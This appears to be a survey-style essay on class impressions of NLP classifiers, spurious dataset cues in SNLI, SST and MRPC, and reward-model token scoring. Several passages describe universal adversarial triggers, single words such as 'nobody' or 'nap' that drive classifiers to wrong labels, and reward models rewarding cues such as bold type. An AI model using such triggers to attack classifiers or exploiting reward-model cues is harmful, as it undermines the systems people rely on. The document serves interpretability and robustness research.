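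The shortened SNLI hypotheses had 1.5 words left on average. People's accuracy on entailment pairs fell from 76% to 28% when they saw the shortened versions, which they found about as sensible as versions with words deleted at random. Feng and colleagues mainly blame overconfidence, because the model had not been trained to be unsure about nonsense. They then trained it to be less certain on shortened inputs, which raised the average remaining length to 2.2 words and left its accuracy on normal examples unchanged.

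This is a problem for class impressions, which are also nonsense that a model classifies with confidence. "Dancing" isn't an obvious cue for contradiction, especially when the premise contains the same word. If it had appeared in an impression, a reader might have invented an explanation involving the annotators. However, a second SNLI model with a different design gave the same label to 81% of a sample of the shortened inputs. That is more agreement than we would expect from the quirks of one network, so some of this behaviour probably comes from the shared training data.

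### Relations between words

Sentiment is fairly close to the additive case. Wang and Manning found that adding word pairs to naive Bayes raised its accuracy on one-sentence film reviews only from 77.9% to 79.0%, and on a set of longer reviews from 83.6% to 86.6%. Most of the information such a model uses is in single words, so a list of strong words is a reasonable summary of it. But the list leaves out phrases like "not an inhumane monster", which comes from a positive review and is made of words that look negative.

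A list of words suits NLI less well because the label depends on both sentences. Singla and colleagues point out that "An older and younger man smiling" is not characteristic of any NLI label.

A purely additive NLI model has one weight for each premise word and one for each hypothesis word. It can't check whether the sentences agree, since that depends on combinations of words. If "sleeping" appeared in the hypothesis half of its impression for contradiction, we could be sure that the model uses the word as a cue whatever the premise. Class impressions are harder to interpret for a model that does NLI properly, because it has to respond to combinations, and "sleeping" might be in its impression only because of something in the premise.

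Interactions between words in one sentence can also mislead a reader. Suppose a sentiment model gives "good" a weight of 1.4, "not" −1, "bad" −2 and "the" 0, and adds 6 when "not" and "bad" occur together. The best two-word text is "not bad", which scores 3, just ahead of "good good" at 2.8. A reader who took this impression word by word would conclude that "bad" counts as praise. But a search that starts from "the the", changes one word at a time and keeps only the best candidate would never find "not bad", because "not" and "bad" each lower the score on their own. It would return "good good", and the reader wouldn't learn that the model can handle negation.

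Feng and colleagues give a real example of a word's importance depending on its neighbours. In a question about a company that won a free advertisement, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least after they deleted one other word. Testing a ten-word impression for this by deleting each word and each pair of words takes 55 runs of the model. These tests would find interactions within the impression, but not the ones that matter in ordinary sentences.

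### Which word cues count as spurious?

Suppose we have established that a model does use "enthrall" or "sleeping". Researchers disagree about whether this is a fault.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the strictest position in *Competency Problems*, arguing that in language understanding, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. In a properly balanced two-label dataset, each label would have probability 1/2 given any one word, and all the information would lie in how words combine. Even "amazing" is suspect, because it can occur in a negated or sarcastic sentence. They accept that exploiting the word is useful if the aim is to classify reviews accurately, but they object that it lets a system do well without understanding how people express sentiment. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what the classifier is for.

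They also propose a test that, unlike PMI, takes account of how often a word occurs:

z = (p̂ − p_0) / √(p_0(1 − p_0)/n)

Here p̂ is the share of the word's n occurrences that have the label, and p_0 is the share expected by chance. In the worked example, "enthrall" gets z = 3.0 and "good" gets 17.3. By chance, one in 512 words that occur nine times would have the positive label every time, and a large vocabulary has thousands of rare words. For the 28,000 words of SNLI, Gardner and colleagues' correction puts the threshold for z at about 5. By that standard "good" would be an artefact and "enthrall" would not, which reverses their order in the lightly smoothed impression.

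"Sleeping" passes easily, with a z of about 12 on Poliak and colleagues' counts. But the words with the highest z in SNLI are "for" and "to" for neutral, and "there" for entailment. These common words only slightly favour one label, so an impression is unlikely to contain them. Someone who accepts the strict definition should therefore expect class impressions to miss some of the spurious cues with the strongest statistical evidence.

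There is some evidence that models pick up such mild cues. Gardner and colleagues gave an SNLI model single words, with the other sentence left empty. The average probability it gave a label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the 50 words with the highest z than for the 50 with the lowest. They warn that one-word inputs may not reflect how the model treats words in context.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects to putting all these correlations in one category. Suppose "pizza" and "amazing" both correlate with positive sentiment in a set of reviews. We can easily imagine a reviewer who dislikes pizza, but hardly one who uses "amazing" as a criticism. Replacing "pizza" in "the pizza was amazing" usually leaves the label unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" changes it. Eisenstein regards "pizza" as the cue to remove, and argues that telling the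 two kinds of correlation apart requires knowledge of the task.

In his model, a word can also matter without being informative on its own. If writers negated exactly half of their sentences, regardless of sentiment, "delicious" would be equally common in positive and negative reviews. Its naive Bayes weight would be zero, so it would not appear in the impression. Yet replacing it with "disappointing" would still reverse the label of any sentence containing it.

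In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) draw a similar distinction with two probabilities. A word's probability of necessity is the chance that the right label would change if another suitable word replaced it. Its probability of sufficiency is the chance that putting it into an example with a different label would change that label to the original one. The name of a film's director is low on both, so a model should ignore it. "Not" is often necessary but rarely sufficient, and a model that ignored it would make mistakes.

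"Enthrall" seems to belong with "not". Replacing "enthrall" with "bore" in "the film will enthrall you" reverses the label, but adding "enthrall" to a bad review may only produce "fails to enthrall". "Sleeping" belongs there too, though less obviously. If the premise shows men playing football, "the men are sleeping" is a contradiction and "the men are running" probably isn't. If the premise shows a man napping on a bench, "the man is sleeping" is entailed. The word is relevant to the answer, but using it without checking the premise is a mistake.

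The two words differ in how far we can trust their correlations in other data. "Enthrall" should go with praise in almost any collection of reviews, whereas "sleeping" goes with contradiction in SNLI largely because annotators took shortcuts. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) makes the same point about negation words, which go with contradiction in crowdsourced data but not in text from more natural settings. We find Eisenstein's and Joshi and colleagues' approach more useful for reading class impressions, since the strict view would make almost any word in one suspect, but it requires the reader to know the task and something about how people collected the data.

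A classifier can also learn a cue that does not predict the class in the original data. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) study systems in which one network selects part of a text and another classifies the text from that part alone, in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*. If the first network selects full stops from positive beer reviews but not from negative ones, the second can learn that a full stop means "positive", even if full stops are equally common in both. Counting full stops in the reviews would not reveal this, but a class impression of the second network might.

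The type of cue also determines how to test for it. For a director's name, one can change the name and check whether the prediction stays the same. That doesn't work for "sleeping", because removing it often should change the prediction. A better test keeps the hypothesis and changes the premise so that the right answer changes, but the new premise may be difficult for reasons unrelated to the cue. Joshi and colleagues tested whether an NLI model treats shared words as proof of entailment, using pairs that share most of their words but are not entailments. The model got 94% right on pairs from an ordinary test set and only 56% on a specially written set with less familiar grammar, so how much it appeared to rely on shared words depended heavily on the test set.

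## What the impressions of trained models contain

Singla and colleagues generated about 1,000 class impressions and printed eleven of them: four for sentiment, three for natural language inference (NLI) and four for paraphrase. The table shows one for each task. The sentiment model is a bidirectional LSTM with ready-made word vectors. The NLI model is ESIM, which Gururangan and colleagues also tested, and the paraphrase model is ALBERT, a smaller variant of BERT.

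| Label | Model and accuracy | First text | Second text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (SST) | bidirectional LSTM, 84.4% | energizes energizes captivated energizes enthrall eye-catching captivating aptitude artistry passion | none |
| Contradiction (SNLI) | ESIM, 86.2% | zucchini restrooms swimming golds weekday rock 4 seven named dart | lynched cardinals giraffes lynched lynched a mown extremist natgeo illustration |
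| Paraphrase (MRPC) | ALBERT, 89.9% | mon submitted icus submit arboretum templar desires them requirements kum | lection rahul organizers postgraduate qualifying your exercises signifies its them |

The label of the first row is easy to guess. The negative impressions are just as clear. One begins "spiritless ill-constructed ill-conceived ill-fitting", and the other contains "laziest", "third-rate" and "untalented". The words are mostly strong and rare, as the theory of linear models would suggest, and neither "good" nor "bad" appears in any of the four impressions.

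The most interesting candidate for a misleading cue may be "direct-to-video", in the second negative impression. It is somewhat like Eisenstein's "pizza", because it describes how a studio released a film, and a reviewer can praise a direct-to-video film. But critics also use it as an insult. Adding it to favourable reviews would show whether it affects the model's predictions on ordinary text.

### Why the NLI impressions are hard to read

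Singla and colleagues call the SNLI impressions "not readily interpretable". None of the three contains "sleeping", "nobody", "animal" or any of the other giveaway words that Gururangan and colleagues describe. Singla and colleagues' explanation is that a review can be positive by itself, whereas a sentence can't be a typical hypothesis by itself.

Some words push ESIM away from entailment almost regardless of the premise, even though the correct label depends on the premise. Singla and colleagues also ran the search on hypotheses alone and built universal triggers from the results. Placing a single word such as "cats" or "zebras" in front of real hypotheses cut ESIM's accuracy on entailment pairs from 91% to below 1%. We would therefore expect to see words like these in an impression for contradiction.

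ESIM may simply be confident about nonsense. Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, tested this on all three tasks with RoBERTa, another relative of BERT. They scrambled real examples in several ways, such as sorting the words alphabetically, and asked people whether the results made sense. People judged more than 90% of the sorted sentences meaningless, but RoBERTa kept its original prediction for 83% of them on SST, 83% on SNLI and 81% on MRPC. Across every kind of scrambling, its average confidence on the three tasks was 99%, 92% and 98%. ESIM and ALBERT behaved similarly on MultiNLI.

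This helps explain why strings of unrelated words can get high class scores. However, it applies to sentiment as much as to the other two tasks, so it doesn't explain why only the sentiment impressions are readable. Saturation doesn't explain this either, at least by itself, because the sentiment impressions are also long enough for the later words to have little effect on the probability, yet most of those words still make sense.

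The score more likely depends on combinations of words. Gupta and colleagues also trained RoBERTa only on shuffled sentences, and it reached 97% of the usual accuracy on normal MultiNLI examples. Such a model apparently makes little use of word order, but it can still compare words across the two sentences. In the contradiction impression, the score might depend on having "zucchini" in the premise and "giraffes" in the hypothesis. Two ten-word sentences contain 100 such pairs, and a reader can't tell which ones affect the score. In sentiment analysis, by contrast, most words affect the score individually.

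The comparison is also flawed because each task has a different model. The sentiment search seems to have used words from film reviews, since few other vocabularies would contain "uncharismatically" or "woe-is-me". ALBERT works with pieces of words, which is probably where "icus" and "lection" come from. Separating the effect of the task from that of the model would require training the same kind of network on all three datasets with similar vocabularies.

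Gupta and colleagues offer a possible way to get more readable impressions. They trained RoBERTa to give scrambled text an extra label, "invalid". The model recognised at least 95% of the scrambled examples in every dataset, and its accuracy on normal text fell by less than two percentage points. A search on such a model would have to find text that the model doesn't label invalid. It might find sentences, or a kind of nonsense that was missing from the training data.

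### Paraphrases with almost nothing in common

Singla and colleagues write that the two sentences in the MRPC row of the table share no vocabulary or topic. They conclude that ALBERT matches sentences by similarity in its internal representation. But both sentences contain "them", and "submitted", "requirements", "postgraduate" and "qualifying" could all come from a text about university applications. The two sentences in the other paraphrase impression also share a word, "nintendo".

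A shared word can't be the whole explanation either, because the sentences in both non-paraphrase impressions share one ("a" in one pair, "an" in the other). Some shared words may influence the classifier more than others. When Gupta and colleagues replaced one sentence of each MRPC pair with the most important word of the other, RoBERTa classified every pair as a paraphrase. "Nintendo" may have the same effect on ALBERT. "Them" seems less likely to, and replacing it in one of the two sentences would show whether it does.

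The idea of an internal similarity match may still be right, but it explains little, because any network that compares two texts uses internal vectors to do it. It is also unclear whether ALBERT's answer is a mistake, since MRPC has no sentence pairs with so little in common.

### Fluent reviews from a text generator

Barbalau, Cosma and colleagues (2020), in *A Generic and Model-Agnostic Exemplar Synthetization Framework for Explainable AI*, obtained readable text by searching only among sentences that a generator can produce. Their generator is a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress a sentence into a list of 128 numbers, called a latent code, and to rebuild the sentence from it. After training, the second half of the network can turn a new code z into a new sentence, G(z).

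The classifier C then returns a probability for each label. The search looks for the code that brings these probabilities closest to a target y:

error(z) = Σ_j [C(G(z))_j − y_j]²

With two labels and a target of (0, 1), 95% confidence in the second label gives an error of 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005.

Barbalau and colleagues assume that only the classifier's outputs are visible, so they can't use its gradients. They use an evolutionary strategy instead, which works by trial and selection:

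1. Draw 50 codes at random, with each number between −5 and 5, and keep the ten with the smallest errors.
2. Make two copies of each, and add a random step to every copy.
3. Keep the best ten of the 30 codes that now exist.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until even the worst of the ten has a small enough error, then return the best.

After the first round, if a code came from an earlier step, its next step is 0.3 times that step plus 0.7 times fresh noise. The earlier step probably went in a useful direction, because the code it produced was selected. Reusing part of the earlier step reduced the average number of model runs from 323 to 263 on a classifier of facial expressions.

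For text, Barbalau and colleagues used a bidirectional LSTM that classifies film reviews from the Large Movie Review Dataset with 85% accuracy. The dataset has 25,000 reviews for training and about as many for testing. They trained the generator on separate data. The classifier assigns a confidence above 95% to all the exemplars they print, many of which are unremarkable. For example, it labels "This is a great film and i recommend it to anyone" as positive and "the final scene in the movie is the worst of the year" as negative.

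Other exemplars have surprising labels. "The film is not that bad" and "the film is not a complete waste of time" are labelled negative, while "the film is well paced and it is not that good" is labelled positive. Barbalau and colleagues explain that the classifier treats sentences with "good" or "great" as positive even when the word is negated, and they say the problem especially affects the negative exemplars. This explanation fits the positive exemplar with "not that good", but none of the printed negative exemplars contains "good" or "great". Four of them negate an unfavourable expression, such as "bad" or "terrible".

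A simpler explanation for both kinds is that the model adds up the effects of single words, and "not" doesn't reverse the word that follows. "Not" might even count as a negative word itself, which would make "not that bad" score worse than "bad". One could check this by comparing the scores of "the film is bad", "the film is not that bad", "the film is good" and "the film is not that good".

Also, not all of these labels are clearly wrong. "Not a complete waste of time" is faint praise, and could easily come from an unfavourable review. The dataset leaves out neutral and nearly neutral reviews, so the model had little chance to learn how to classify lukewarm ones. Its high confidence is more clearly a fault than its choice of label.

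Some features of the exemplars come from the generator. The missing verbs in "It a good movie but it not worth a watch" don't mean that the classifier prefers bad grammar. Nearly every exemplar mentions a film because the generator produces sentences about films. A cue that the generator never produces can't appear, however strongly the classifier responds to it. The search also stops once the classifier's confidence is high enough, rather than continuing to the highest possible score, which probably helps to keep the sentences ordinary.

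### Recent work on larger models

As of 2026, no one seems to have published a class impression of a text classifier built from a large language model. *UNBOX* (2026) describes a search that maximises a class score using only the classifier's outputs, but it applies to image classifiers. A language model rewrites a description, an image generator turns it into a picture, and the picture's class score guides the next rewrite.

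In *Label Forensics*, the closest recent work on text, Du, Yang and colleagues (2025) assume they can see only the label the classifier chooses, not even the class scores. They start with words from WordNet, a database of English word meanings, and have a language model write a sentence about each. They sort the sentences by the classifier's label and prefer those that keep their label through many rewordings. A language model then suggests a short description of what the selected sentences have in common.

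Du and colleagues tested five classifiers, including several from the BERT family. For an emotion classifier, the descriptions were close to the real labels, with "joy, cheerfulness" for joy and "fear, danger" for fear. For a spam filter, the descriptions were "irrationality, trustlessness" for spam and "brightness, cleanliness" for legitimate mail. A spam filter is unlikely to have learned much about cleanliness, so these abstract words more likely reflect the WordNet starting points and the language model that wrote the sentences.

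Du and colleagues also applied the method to a classifier that someone had uploaded without documentation. The sentences with label 1 were mostly favourable and those with label 0 mostly critical, so they inferred that the classifier detects sentiment. Class impressions could realistically be used this way too. But nobody has confirmed their inference, and it doesn't show which words the classifier relies on.

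### Scoring every possible one-word answer

For large models, the best evidence comes from reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. Developers usually make them from a language model by replacing its output layer with one that returns a single number. They then train it on pairs of answers in which people have marked the one they prefer. The usual formula is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

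where r is the reward and σ is the sigmoid function. This is the same as a softmax over two logits, but the comparison is different. A class score compares several labels for one text, and a reward compares several answers to one prompt. Adding 10 to every reward would leave the formula's predictions unchanged, so a single reward means nothing without others to compare it with.

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, studied ten reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer, about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma 2. Because they tested every token, the highest-scoring one is certain, and a strange result can't be due to a search that got stuck.

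The highest-scoring words make sense but differ between models. One Llama model gives its highest reward, 3.36, to "freedom". "LOVE" gets 3.25, so by the formula people would prefer "freedom" only 53% of the time. A Gemma model from the same developer favours "love", "wonder" and "sonder", a word that the writer John Koenig coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own.

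The lowest-scoring inputs are more revealing. For the Llama model, they are mostly code fragments, and for the Gemma model, they include slurs and words for violent crimes. But "homosexuals" also scores near the bottom for Llama, as does "blacks" for Gemma. Christian and colleagues compared the models with a website where people rank things against each other. Out of more than 7,000 items, users ranked "Black people" at about 203, while the average rank across the models was about 6,590. The website's users are not a representative sample, but a gap this large is hard to dismiss. The suggested cause, which Christian and colleagues did not test, is that such words often appear in rejected answers in the training data.

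A high reward may also have little to do with the question. "Sonder", "depends" and "impossible" score well both as the best thing ever and as the worst. Comparing the scores for two prompts, or a classifier's logits for two labels, is a simple way to find such words.

The maximum is certain only among one-token answers. When Christian and colleagues used a gradient-based search to find answers of two or three tokens for the Gemma model, one result was "LOVE" between double asterisks, which chatbots use for bold type. It scored 9.05, compared with 4.56 for "LOVE" alone. Bold type doesn't make the answer better, so this looks like a spurious cue, and a list of the best single tokens doesn't show how large its effect is.

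Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, investigated why some reward models favour "love" and others "freedom". Over 54 prompts, Gemma reward models tended to favour words about relationships, and Llama reward models favoured words about individual achievement. The original language models differed in the same way. The difference also appeared when the researchers trained new reward models on identical preference data, and it shrank noticeably only with about 100,000 or more preference pairs.

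BERT and ALBERT learn from a large amount of general text before they are trained as classifiers. A surprising word in one of their class impressions may come from that text, in which case the labelled dataset would contain no trace of it. This is less likely for the sentiment LSTM, because only its word vectors come from earlier training.

### Seeing what one expects

The printed examples are a small and possibly unrepresentative sample. Singla and colleagues give no rule for choosing their eleven impressions, and Barbalau and colleagues say they selected theirs. Authors prefer clear or striking examples. Printing a random sample, with the class score of each impression, would make the results much easier to judge.

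Even with a fair sample, a reader can find patterns that may not be there. In the SNLI impression for entailment, the premise has specific words like "gecko", "sprinter" and "dogtrack", and the hypothesis has general ones like "civilization", "physical" and "body". The neutral impression reverses this, with "group" and "person" in the premise and "ratatouille" and "buttercups" in the hypothesis. This pattern closely matches the annotators' shortcuts of making captions vaguer for entailment and adding details for neutral.

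But someone who had never heard of those shortcuts would probably see only nonsense. The words "biathlon" and "muffler" in the entailment hypothesis also don't fit the pattern. If the pattern is real, swapping the premise and the hypothesis should often swap the two labels, and most of the other SNLI impressions should show the same contrast.

The sentiment impressions have the opposite problem because they look right too easily. They contain plausible words such as "captivating" and "enthrall", but ten positive adjectives from a thesaurus would be as convincing. Plausibility is therefore weak evidence that the search has found the words that matter most to this model.

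Synthetic inputs are more informative when they reveal something unexpected. *ContextBench* (2025) gives an example involving an internal feature of a language model. The real texts that most activated the feature suggested that it responds to recent celebrities, but synthesised prompts that mentioned famous people from the past activated it even more strongly.

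## Comparing impression words with the training data and inserting them into real examples

Readers may disagree about how plausible an impression looks. Comparing it with the training data is a firmer check, because words that a model has learned to associate with a label should also occur with that label in the data. Singla and colleagues made this comparison for all three tasks. Anyone who has the training data could also find the cues by counting words, so the comparison is mainly useful for testing the method. If impressions contain cues already known from the data, there is reason to trust them on models whose training data are unavailable.

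### Do impression words go with one label?

The first measure is the entropy of the labels that occur with a word:

H(word) = − Σ_k p(k | word) log₂ p(k | word)

Here p(k | word) is the share of the word's occurrences that have label k. The entropy is zero if the word always occurs with the same label. It is highest if the word is equally common with every label, which gives 1 bit for two labels and 1.58 bits for three. The word "sleeping" has 88% of its occurrences in contradictions, so its entropy is 0.65 bits if the rest are split equally between entailment and neutral.

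Singla and colleagues compared the average entropy of impression words with that of 350 words drawn at random from each dataset's vocabulary. The impression words had lower entropy in all three datasets, so they separate the labels better than random words do.

It is hard to judge how much better the impression words are than the random sample, because entropy is very sensitive to how rare words are treated. A word that occurs once has zero entropy without smoothing, because it appears with only one label, but nearly the highest possible entropy with smoothing. Most words in a vocabulary are rare, so the choice of whether to smooth could make the random sample look either very good or very bad. The paper specifies smoothing for PMI but not for entropy. Random words with the same frequencies as the impression words would make a fairer comparison.

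It is also somewhat unclear where the probabilities come from, because the paper describes Y, the variable for the label, as "a model class". If they came from the model's own predictions, low entropy would be almost guaranteed, since the search looks for words that move those predictions. Singla and colleagues probably counted words in the data, because they later write that one can find such words from the dataset itself by computing entropy.

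They also plotted the impression words in two dimensions using t-SNE, which places similar vectors close together. Words from different labels formed separate clusters. If the vectors are the model's word embeddings, the search could produce this pattern by itself. It picks candidates by the dot product of their embeddings with a gradient, so the embeddings of the words it finds for one label will tend to point in similar directions, whatever was in the training data.

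### High percentiles and middling averages

Entropy does not depend on which label a word goes with, so "sleeping" would have the same entropy if 88% of its occurrences were in entailments. Singla and colleagues therefore also computed each word's PMI with the label of its impression, after adding 10 to the counts, and ranked the vocabulary by PMI. A word at the 99th percentile has a higher PMI with the label than 99% of words.

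| Label | Some impression words above the 99th percentile | Average percentile of impression words |
|---|---|---|
| Positive (SST) | beautifully, wonderful, enjoyable | 73.9 |
| Negative (SST) | dull, worst, suffers | 78.0 |
| Entailment (SNLI) | human, athletic, martial | 70.9 |
| Neutral (SNLI) | about, treasure, headed | 69.0 |
| Contradiction (SNLI) | naked, sleeping, tv | 67.9 |
| Paraphrase (MRPC) | experts, such, only | 77.2 |
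| Not a paraphrase (MRPC) | drug, biological, important | 81.9 |

"Sleeping" is at the 99.97th percentile for contradiction and evidently appears in some of the unprinted impressions, so the search recovered one of the best-known annotation artefacts without using the data. "Drug" may be a less familiar cue, since two sentences about drugs can easily be paraphrases.

However, the paper lists only five words for each label, and a large enough set of random words would also include some with high percentiles. The five words for neutral are all above the 98.8th percentile, and we would expect about five words that high among 430 random ones. If these are the five highest in the neutral impressions, they could be there by luck. Luck is a much less likely explanation for contradiction, where all five words are above 99.9, because it would take roughly 7,000 random words to match them.

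The averages are more informative than the examples. Random words would average about 50, so averages of 68 to 82 indicate a real but moderate association. An average of 68 could result from about a third of the words being near the top of the ranking and the rest being spread evenly over it. For an average of 82, nearly two thirds would have to be near the top. Other mixtures are possible, but if this one is roughly right, a word picked from an SNLI impression has perhaps a one in three chance of being a strong cue.

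A word with a low percentile may still affect the model. Smoothing moves rare words towards the middle of the ranking, which probably lowers the scores of words like "ill-constructed". In SNLI, a word may raise the class score only in combination with a word in the other sentence. But some of the words are probably filler, chosen after the probability had saturated.

The percentiles also cover only words that appeared in impressions. They don't show how many of the strongest cues are missing, which someone checking a model for misleading cues would want to know. For instance, "nobody" is not among the five words listed for contradiction, although it goes with that label more reliably than "sleeping" does. It would be useful to report the share of each label's 50 highest-ranked words that appear in at least one impression.

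### Universal triggers

High PMI means that a word and a class are associated in the training data, but the model may not have learned that association. Wallace and colleagues tested how models respond to such words by adding them to real examples. Their universal triggers for SNLI are single words placed before the hypothesis. Adding "nobody" reduced ESIM's accuracy on entailment pairs from 89.5% to 0.03%.

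They also recorded which labels the predictions changed to, using Decomposable Attention, a simpler NLI model. It classified 99.4% of the entailment pairs as contradictions when "nobody" was added in front, and 98.4% as neutral when "championship" was added instead. Each word moved nearly all the predictions to one label, which is a more specific effect than the confusion we might expect from any odd word at the start of a sentence.

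Wallace and colleagues computed PMI percentiles for ten trigger words per label. The averages of these percentiles are compared below with the averages for impression words.

| Label | Trigger words from real data | Words in class impressions |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 99.4 | 67.9 |
| Neutral | 89.9 | 69.0 |
| Entailment | 76.3 | 70.9 |

The two columns are only roughly comparable, because Wallace and colleagues added 100 to the counts instead of 10 and listed only successful triggers. Still, the difference for contradiction is large. A one-word trigger has to change the prediction by itself, while an impression can include words that have little effect on it. Very short impressions might therefore be better for finding single-word cues in a model.

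Words chosen for their high PMI can also change a model's predictions. Wallace and colleagues put words with a high PMI for contradiction in front of entailment hypotheses. "No", "tv" and "naked" each reduced the accuracy of Decomposable Attention from 89.5% to below 4%. Singla and colleagues list "tv" and "naked" among their impression words for contradiction, so at least two of those impression words have both a high PMI and a known effect on a model.

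However, the triggers "conspicuous" and "environments" are at only the 22nd and 31st percentiles for entailment, and "adoptive" is at the 27th for neutral, so the data give little reason to expect these words to favour those labels. A surprising word in an impression could likewise affect the model without being a cue in the dataset.

### Triggers made from impressions

Singla and colleagues looked for triggers using class impressions in place of real examples. On SST, their trigger reduced accuracy on positive reviews from 93.6% to 9.6%. On SNLI, a single word reduced accuracy on entailment pairs from about 91% to below 1%. These triggers were about as effective as those found using real data.

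The results for paraphrases were weaker. ALBERT's accuracy fell from 95% to 45% on paraphrases and from 80.9% to 61.6% on other pairs, although the paper's text describes both as reductions of more than 70%.

The sentiment experiment tests whether impressions can stand in for real reviews during the search for triggers. It doesn't establish that impressions capture what the model has learned about each label, because it doesn't test the words in them. Both groups excluded words on a standard list of sentiment words from their triggers, since adding "awful" to a review would unsurprisingly make it negative. Most of the words that make the sentiment impressions readable are therefore the kind of word that the triggers were not supposed to contain. The exclusion was incomplete, since the trigger that reached 9.6% includes "useless".

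*Exploring the Vulnerability of Natural Language Processing Models via Universal Adversarial Texts*, by Li, Liu and colleagues, searches for triggers using a single ordinary sentence and slightly altered copies of its embeddings in place of real examples. For most of the SST models, the resulting triggers were about as effective as those from real data, and 16 of 21 trigger words were the same. The method failed on some other models, especially convolutional networks trained on Yelp reviews. Li and colleagues conclude that class impressions make the search faster but are not necessary. If one arbitrary sentence often works as well, the success of triggers found with class impressions is weak evidence that the impressions summarize a label well.

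The SNLI triggers seem to reflect something more general than one network's quirks, because triggers found on ESIM also worked on Decomposable Attention. The two models may have learned the same cues from the same data, or the triggers may have transferred because both models use GloVe, a set of ready-made word vectors. Li and colleagues found that triggers transfer best between models with the same ready-made vectors. However, Wallace and colleagues also tested their triggers on a model with ELMo embeddings, which they had not used in the search. "Nobody" reduced that model's accuracy on entailment pairs from 90.9% to 0.5%, so the shared data is the better explanation in that case.

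Li and colleagues also found that the link between triggers and training data depends on the type of model. For LSTMs and convolutional networks, the trigger words mostly occurred with the target label in the data. For a network with a single self-attention layer, in which each word's representation draws on all the others, they often did not. One of its triggers, "mess", occurred 30 times in the data, only once with the target label.

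BERT and its relatives consist mainly of self-attention layers, so their impressions might also be less closely tied to the labelled data. The one relevant result for class impressions suggests the opposite, since the impression words of ALBERT, one of these models, have slightly higher average percentiles than those of the sentiment LSTM. But the datasets also differ, so this comparison is inconclusive.

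### Putting impression words into real hypotheses

To test impression words on SNLI, Singla and colleagues took the first word of each impression, tried these words on impressions of the other labels, and kept the most effective ones. They then put each of these words in front of real hypotheses and measured ESIM's accuracy.

| Label of the impression | Label of the real examples | Accuracy before | Accuracy after adding each word |
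|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Entailment | 91% | ballet 5%, nap 2%, olives 9% |
| Neutral | Entailment | 91% | championship 0.1%, semifinals 0.9%, aunts 0.5% |
| Contradiction | Neutral | 88% | nap 14%, hubble 21%, snakes 9% |
| Entailment | Neutral | 88% | beatboxing 77%, insects 68%, reclining 83% |
| Entailment | Contradiction | 79% | qualities 70%, coexist 71%, stressful 70% |
| Neutral | Contradiction | 79% | disoriented 69%, arousing 67%, championship 65% |

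"Nap" has the largest effect of the contradiction words, reducing accuracy on entailment pairs from 91% to 2%. "Championship" is also one of the triggers that Wallace and colleagues found using real data. Accuracy on contradiction examples falls much less, from 79% to about 70%, whichever word is added.

In the table, contradiction words reduce the accuracy on entailment examples from 91% to below 10%, while entailment words have little effect. The paper's discussion reverses this result by mistake. It attributes the drop to entailment words in contradiction examples and says that contradiction words have no appreciable effect on other examples.

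The error matters because Singla and colleagues argue that a label with fewer artefacts is more robust. With the direction corrected, the results are close to the opposite of what they would expect, because contradiction has words that are very effective when added to other examples, and its own examples are the hardest to change.

Wallace and colleagues found the same asymmetry and suggested a different reason for part of it. NLI models tend to predict entailment when the two sentences share many words, and a fixed trigger can't increase the overlap for every pair. This explains why it is hard to push examples towards entailment, but not why neutral words fail to turn contradictions into neutral pairs. Perhaps many contradictory hypotheses already contain strong cues of their own, so one more word makes less difference.

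The drop from 91% to 2% is weaker evidence than it looks, because adding a word can change the correct answer. The premise "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails the hypothesis "Some men are playing a sport". Putting "nap" in front of the hypothesis makes it ungrammatical, but it also adds something the premise doesn't support, so a careful reader might well say it is no longer entailed. A model that checked every word of the hypothesis against the premise would give the same answer without relying on any spurious cue.

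A control with random words would help to separate these explanations, but the published results don't include one. If a hundred random nouns reduced accuracy on entailment pairs to 10% on average, the effect of "nap" would hardly be unusual. The table also has no results for entailment words added to entailment examples, which would show how much accuracy drops just from adding a word.

The neutral examples are better evidence. A neutral hypothesis already contains something that the premise leaves open, so one more unsupported word should usually leave it neutral. Yet inserting "snakes", from a contradiction impression, reduces accuracy to 9%, while inserting "insects", from an entailment impression, reduces it only to 68%. Both words name animals that are unlikely to be in the photo, so a good reader would have little reason to treat them so differently. The difference suggests that ESIM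 associates "snakes" with contradiction, as it does "cats".

The selection of words also limits what we can conclude. Singla and colleagues chose them by their effect on impressions, not on real examples, so the fact that the effects carried over to real examples counts in the method's favour. But the results describe only the best first words, and many words in the other nine positions of an impression may have no such effect. The average effect of all the words in an impression would be more useful to someone reading an unfamiliar one.

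### Do the models ignore the premise?

Singla and colleagues conclude that models "represent their classes with dataset artefacts". As evidence, they report that triggers from hypothesis-only impressions were about as effective as those made from both sentences.

This is more direct than training a separate classifier on hypotheses, as Gururangan and colleagues did, because it uses the model being studied. Single words also carry much of the information that such a classifier uses. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, a simple model using words and negations predicted with more than 78% accuracy whether a hypothesis-only model would be highly confident.

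But *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) points out a weakness in testing a model without the premise. A model trained on pairs of sentences may behave strangely when one is missing, so its response doesn't show how it treats complete pairs. The triggers do work on complete pairs, but the largest reported effects are on entailment examples, where the added word can change the right answer.

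Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, avoided both problems by keeping the hypothesis and rewriting the premise so that the correct label changed. In one example, the hypothesis is "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert". It contradicts the original premise, in which she is walking the ox in a green field. In the new premise, she sits on the ox as it carries her through the Sahara, which entails the hypothesis.

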